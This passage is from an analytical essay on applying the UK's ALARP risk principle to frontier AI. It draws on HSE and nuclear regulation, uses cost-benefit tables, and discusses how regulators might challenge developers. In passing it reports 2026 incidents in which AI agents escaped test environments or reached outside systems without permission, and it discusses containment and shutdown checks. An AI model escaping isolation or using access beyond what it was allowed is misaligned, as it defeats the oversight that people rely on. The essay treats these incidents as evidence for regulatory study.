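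Risk still matters when HSE decides which practices to recognise, because HSE must be satisfied that a practice takes account of the costs, the benefits and the risks to individuals and society. But HSE does this once for a whole industry, through discussions with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others, who can accept a practice for different reasons. A sceptic about AI catastrophe might accept strict security for a model's weights because it also protects the company from industrial espionage.

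At sites where one event could harm many people, HSE expects the duty holder to apply the relevant good practice, and also to look for further effective measures and adopt those that are reasonably practicable. Where the potential consequences are severe, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* adds that designers of complex, hazardous facilities must consider the whole facility as well as its parts, because combining safe parts can create new risks. The same could happen when a company gives a well-tested model access to software tools, or lets many copies of it work together.

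A new technology may have no relevant good practice. HSE then has duty holders compare the risk with the sacrifice from first principles, and says that common sense or professional judgement is often enough. A measure that is simple and cheap and reduces the risk significantly is probably required, while one that is clearly very expensive and reduces the risk only marginally probably isn't. This works for safeguards outside the contested range, but not for the £50 million safeguard, because the assessors disagree about whether its reduction in risk is marginal.

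### The escape tunnel

In *Determination of ALARP in conditions of uncertainty* (2000), Rimington, a former head of HSE, and Trbojevic, a risk consultant, argue that when an accident could be very large and the estimates of its risk are very uncertain, figures for cost and risk cannot by themselves show that the risk is ALARP. They say the answer has to come from repeated challenge by a regulator who can demand "another go at the problem".

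The inspector may start from what is technically feasible instead of what the operator has proposed. She doesn't design the safeguard, but she can ask the operator to protect against a worst case, however unlikely it seems, or show that the cost and difficulty rule this out. The operator has the burden of proof, so an unconvincing answer leads to another round of questions.

Their example is a floating vessel that processes and stores oil offshore. The operator's safety case accepted that a large cloud of gas could collect between the process deck and the deck below and explode. An escape tunnel would take workers from the process area to their accommodation. The operator's model predicted an explosion pressure of about 0.1 bar, and the operator called even that figure pessimistic because the model assumed that gas filled the whole space and ignited at the worst point. The designers rated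 the tunnel for 0.5 bar.

Rimington and Trbojevic report that the tunnel failed the test anyway. Nobody had validated the pressure model for a space so large and complicated, so there was no evidence that 0.1 bar was pessimistic or that 0.5 bar was enough. The operator had also failed to show that such an explosion was not reasonably foreseeable. It could have built the tunnel to withstand the greatest pressure the supporting structure could take, or looked for a different kind of tunnel if that was too low. It could also have investigated how much reserve strength the structure and tunnel had, and whether fire or smoke could get in through cracks.

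The inspector could reach this verdict without knowing the probability of an explosion. She needed only to see that the safety margin relied on an untested model and that the operator had not explored some feasible improvements.

### The cliff edge

Repeated challenge needs a stopping point, and Rimington and Trbojevic suggest looking for a "cliff edge", where the cost of further improvement starts to rise steeply after a series of relatively cheap gains. If the operator can show that it has reached one, they regard this as a powerful indication that it has done enough.

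The table gives the extra cost and extra benefit of each step in a hypothetical series of improvements to one AI safeguard. It assumes the same catastrophe as before, which kills 10,000 people, and a disproportion factor of 10.

| Step | Extra cost a year | Extra share of the original risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £100,000 | 30% | 1 in 600,000 |
| Second | £200,000 | 30% | 1 in 300,000 |
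| Third | £200,000 | 15% | 1 in 150,000 |
| Fourth | £400 million | 5% | 1 in 25 |

If the defensible estimates run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year, a thousandfold range, every assessor still requires the first three steps and lets the company refuse the fourth.

A smaller cliff would not produce that agreement. If the fourth step cost £4 million, it would still cost 60 times as much as the third for each unit of risk removed, and most engineers would call that a cliff. But its break-even probability would be 1 in 2,500, so the pessimist would require it and the sceptic would not. A cliff gives the same verdict on every estimate only if the cost per unit of risk rises by at least the factor by which the estimates differ. A regulator could still adopt a convention of stopping at any clear cliff, which would make the result predictable, though the pessimist would find it too lenient.

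The cost of some AI safeguards may never jump sharply as they are extended. A tenth week of testing before release, for example, probably costs a company about as much as the ninth. With other safeguards, the jump might be very steep. Limiting the websites that an AI agent can visit may be cheap, but cutting it off from the internet could make it useless to most customers. A regulator would need the companies' own cost figures to tell these cases apart.

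### Challenging an AI developer

The tests that companies run on their models are a close parallel to the escape tunnel. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a test may understate what a model can do if the model gets less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also alter the result. An inspector could therefore treat a reassuring test score much as the inspector on the oil vessel should have treated the 0.1 bar prediction.

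She might ask the company what would stop an agent after it escaped from its test environment. The company could answer that the agent has no passwords for outside systems, that its network connection is limited, and that staff can shut it down within minutes. She could check each claim, and if the shutdown had never been tried at full scale, she could tell the company to try it.

The worst case for AI is less limited than it was on the vessel. Engineers could work out how much pressure the deck would bear, and there was no point in making the tunnel stronger than that. But if an inspector asks a company to withstand an AI system that can defeat every control, the only feasible answer may be not to build the system. The company would reply that this was grossly disproportionate, and the argument would again depend on the probability of catastrophe. Rimington and Trbojevic would probably expect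 this, since they accept that cost still has to be compared with risk reduction.

Two equally competent inspectors could also disagree about when to stop, with one satisfied after two rounds and the other demanding a third. Opposite verdicts of this kind make the gross disproportion test undecidable. Rimington and Trbojevic say that an inspector must not unreasonably withhold or delay her agreement, and that an operator can appeal. Publishing decisions would also help, because a company could point to a case where the regulator had accepted a similar answer.

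Repeated challenge could also add to the excessive caution that the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained about. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the taskforce suggested that companies may over-design a project so that it passes the first time, because a second application is expensive. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR has since revised its guidance to get clearer and more proportionate safety arguments from industry. An AI company racing its rivals would have an even stronger reason to avoid another round of challenge. It might add safeguards, but it might also release the model in a country with no inspector.

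### What could count as good practice in late 2026

A regulator applying ALARP to frontier AI could draw on the safety frameworks that developers publish, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) and guidance from the American standards agency NIST. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) compares all three with established risk management. The table lists the most plausible candidates and the main difficulty the paper finds with each.

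| Practice | Where it appears | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards | Developers' frameworks | Companies apply them differently and often leave no safety margin |
| Assessment by independent outsiders | EU code and NIST guidance, under certain conditions | No consensus on how much access assessors need |
| Monitoring after release | EU code and NIST guidance | Reporting is largely voluntary and patchy |
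| Written reasons for releasing a model | EU code, and safety cases at some developers | The methods are immature and cannot rule out unknown risks |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | Technical research | It is costly and error-prone, and works better for some dangers than others |

Outside assessment and written reasons come closest to meeting HSE's requirement that good practice be clearly specified. An inspector can easily check whether a company has hired an assessor or written down its reasons. But neither measure makes the model safer unless the company acts on what it learns. HSE also prefers controls that remove a hazard at its source to procedures that people have to follow.

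Filtering the training data is the nearest AI equivalent to removing a hazard at its source. If a model never learns how to make a pathogen, nobody can trick it into explaining how. *Open Problems* cites emerging evidence that filtering can keep models from learning complex scientific subjects but does less to prevent simpler tendencies such as toxic language. Filtering is therefore more promising against misuse than against a model that pursues its own aims. It also fits Rimington and Trbojevic's observation that the cheapest safety improvements are available at the design stage, since a company can't easily filter the data after training the model.

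Capability thresholds are the most developed candidate, and they apply whatever anyone thinks about the probability of catastrophe. *Open Problems* criticises them for showing that harm is possible without showing how likely or severe it would be. For a regulator who has given up on agreeing a probability, the same feature is an advantage, because sceptics and pessimists can agree from the same test result that a model has crossed the threshold.

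Using a threshold would still require agreement on where to set it. Companies disagree even about what should happen when a threshold is crossed. Some would halt development or release, while others would strengthen security and safeguards. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every aircraft manufacturer. An AI regulator could similarly set one threshold and one response for every developer. The regulator could also require the safety margin in the EU code, which allows for weak tests, later gains in capability and users who get round the safeguards.

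The EU code lets companies describe a risk in words, such as "moderate", or place it in a matrix of likelihood and impact. This avoids false precision, but it can hide a dispute. A sceptic who puts the chance of a catastrophe this year at 1 in 100,000 and a pessimist who puts it at 1 in 100 could both call it "unlikely". If the required safeguards depended on that word, their disagreement might not show until someone asked how much the company should spend.

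HSE expects new installations to meet current good practice, but existing ones to meet it only so far as is reasonably practicable. If a regulator treated each new frontier model as a new installation, the standard could rise quickly, because new models appear far more often than new chemical plants. The rule would have less effect on older models still in use.

### Who would set the standard

The companies that build frontier models know the most about controlling them, so they would probably write much of the good practice, and they would have an interest in keeping it cheap. If every company left out the same expensive safeguard, each could point to the others and say it was following the industry standard. A test based on good practice could then require less of them than a gross disproportion test that used a pessimist's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

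A control counts as good practice only once the regulator has recognised it, so she can reject one however many companies use it. According to a new ONR policy, described alongside Wangmo's report, good practice is a regulatory concept that no law prescribes. It can come from industry or abroad, but ONR's inspectors make their own judgement. ONR's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026) describes a new team that holds workshops for inspectors and companies to clear up misunderstandings of the concept.

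The same rule limits a regulator's ability to hold every company to the standard of the most careful one. HSE tells its staff not to enforce an unusually high standard just because a few employers have adopted it, and allows those employers to relax to the accepted level later. If one AI developer spent heavily on security, a regulator would have to evaluate the measures before imposing them on competitors. This spares companies from having to copy every precaution a rival takes, but gives a careful company little assurance that others will have to follow.

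It is less certain whether a regulator could judge the companies' proposals independently. *Open Problems* warns that the expertise and computing power for rigorous evaluation are concentrated in a few organisations. In early audits described as external, the developer often chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and might have been able to block the publication of bad results. The paper lists possible remedies, such as pooled funding, rotating assignments from a regulator's list of auditors, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Without such remedies, a regulator with the power to reject an industry standard might lack the knowledge to do so.

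### Adopting some safeguards now and others later

A regulator can require the cheap safeguards now, set conditions under which the expensive ones become compulsory, and have someone collect evidence in the meantime. In the running example, every assessor already requires a safeguard that removes 30% of the risk for less than £600,000 a year, so a company would have no good reason to wait to adopt it.

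Regulators should make expensive safeguards conditional on events that people can observe. For example, a regulator might require much stricter access controls if a trial showed that a model substantially improved novices' success at dangerous laboratory work. A sceptic about catastrophe could accept this rule because she expects the trial to find no such improvement, and a pessimist could accept it because he expects the trial to find one. They could agree on the rule before knowing the result.

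Timing is the main difficulty. If a safeguard takes six months to build, the condition has to be met at least six months before the danger arrives, and forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. A company could build the safeguard in advance and leave it switched off, which would cost more than waiting but less than running it. The regulator would also have to hold the company to the condition, since a company that set its own condition might loosen it when a competitor was catching up.

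A staged decision also has to be reversible. HSE's guidance allows for this, because it has inspectors press for stronger controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly more dangerous than people thought, and accept weaker ones when the evidence shows it is significantly less dangerous, as long as the risk remains ALARP. A company might object less to an expensive safeguard if it knew that good evidence could end the requirement.

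### What evidence is worth

Rimington and Trbojevic point out that precautions usually cost far more than gathering and properly considering evidence. How much a regulator or company should spend on evidence about a question depends on whether the answer could change its decision. Economists measure this as the value of information, the average improvement in the outcome from knowing the answer before choosing.

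Take the £50 million safeguard and count the harm without a disproportion factor. Suppose the annual probability of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The safeguard prevents £60 million of expected harm a year in the first case and £60,000 in the second. The average is about £30 million, so without further evidence it is better to refuse the safeguard.

If research then showed that the probability was 1 in 100, adopting the safeguard would bring a net gain of £10 million a year. If it showed 1 in 100,000, the company would refuse, as it would have without the research. The research therefore has a 50% chance of producing a £10 million gain, and is worth at most £5 million a year. A result that stayed valid for ten years could be worth up to £50 million before discounting, but AI changes so fast that few results are likely to last that long.

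Evidence is rarely conclusive, and inconclusive evidence can be worth much less. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time. If it supports the higher probability of catastrophe, the chance that this probability is correct rises from 50% to 80%, but the safeguard is worth its cost only if that chance exceeds about 83%. No result from the study would change the decision, so the study is worth nothing for this purpose. A study that was right 90% of the time would be worth about £2 million a year.

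The even odds are also open to dispute. The sceptic would put most of the weight on 1 in 100,000 and the pessimist on 1 in 100, so they would disagree about how much to spend on settling which figure is right.

| Chance that the true probability is 1 in 100 | Best choice without evidence | Most that a certain answer is worth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Refuse | £100,000 |
| 10% | Refuse | £1 million |
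| 50% | Refuse | £5 million |
| 83% | Refuse, by a small margin | £8.3 million |
| 99% | Adopt | £500,000 |

Someone who is nearly sure of either answer sees little point in the research. It is most valuable to someone who is close to changing her mind, and perhaps few of the people who argue about AI risk in public are close to doing so.

With a disproportion factor of 10, the average benefit at even odds counts as about £300 million a year, well above the £50 million cost, so the company should adopt the safeguard while it waits. Research would then be valuable mainly because it might show that the company could stop using the safeguard. A certain answer is worth up to £24.7 million a year, nearly five times its value without the factor. The factor therefore gives a company that wants to avoid the expense a good reason to fund the research.

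No study is likely to settle the probability of catastrophe soon, because the forecasters' disagreement narrowed so little even under favourable conditions. It may be easier to find out how well a safeguard works. Suppose a pessimist puts the annual probability at 1 in 100 and thinks the £50 million safeguard is equally likely to remove 10% or 90% of the risk. On ordinary values she would adopt it, and a conclusive test of its effectiveness would be worth up to £15 million a year to her, because it might save the company from paying for a safeguard that removes only 10% of the risk. The sceptic would see no value in the test, because he would refuse the safeguard even if it removed 90% of the risk.

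### Near misses

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the risk of accidents that have hardly ever happened. They combine two kinds of diagram described in *Open Problems*. A fault tree traces an accident back to its possible causes, and an event tree follows a first failure forward to its possible outcomes. Some of the numbers come from near misses, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls accident precursors and has studied since 1979. For each one, its analysts estimate how likely damage to the reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong.

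Suppose that over 1,000 reactor-years of operation, the main cooling system failed 20 times and the backup worked every time. If tests show that the backup fails once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both systems is about 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year. Engineers can calculate this before any reactor has lost both systems because they know what the remaining barriers are and have tested them many times.

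In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents got out of test environments or reached outside systems without permission. The incidents are good evidence about the barriers that failed. They show that companies cannot assume isolation will work, and they make it harder for a company to claim that an escape is not reasonably foreseeable. If companies also reported how many times they ran such agents, a regulator could estimate how often isolation fails.

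She could not calculate a probability of catastrophe from that, because nobody has tested the rest of the event tree. Suppose there were ten such incidents a year. A pessimist who thought each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe would estimate the risk at 1 in 100 a year, while a sceptic who thought the chance was 1 in a million would estimate it at 1 in 100,000. Their estimates would differ by a factor of a thousand even though they agreed about everything that had happened.

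The pessimist and the sceptic might also draw opposite lessons from the same incident. The pessimist would notice that an agent got out, and the sceptic that people found and stopped it before anyone died. In a nuclear plant, engineers can settle this kind of argument by checking how reliable the backup is. For AI, the backup includes the company's staff, other companies' security and perhaps the chance that the agent won't try to do more damage. None of these has a known failure rate.

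The available records make failure rates harder to estimate. *Open Problems* notes that AI incident databases resemble those in aviation and cybersecurity, but that participation is voluntary and the databases do not work well together. Disclosed incidents could rise because agents have become more dangerous, because companies are running more of them, or because companies have become more honest. A failure rate measured on this year's models also may not apply to next year's, whereas a reactor's backup pump stays much the same for decades.

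Even so, an incident could change some verdicts. If it led both assessors to triple their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, the estimates would still differ by a factor of 1,000, but the lower one would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 33,000. At a disproportion factor of 10, both assessors would then require a safeguard that removed 30% of the risk if it cost up to £1.8 million a year, compared with £600,000 before the incident.

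A regulator could also respond to an escape without revising anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. She could ask the company why its isolation failed, have it test the repair, and consider whether to recognise the stronger isolation as good practice for every developer. The sceptic and the pessimist could both support that, since both have reason to stop AI agents breaking into other people's computers.
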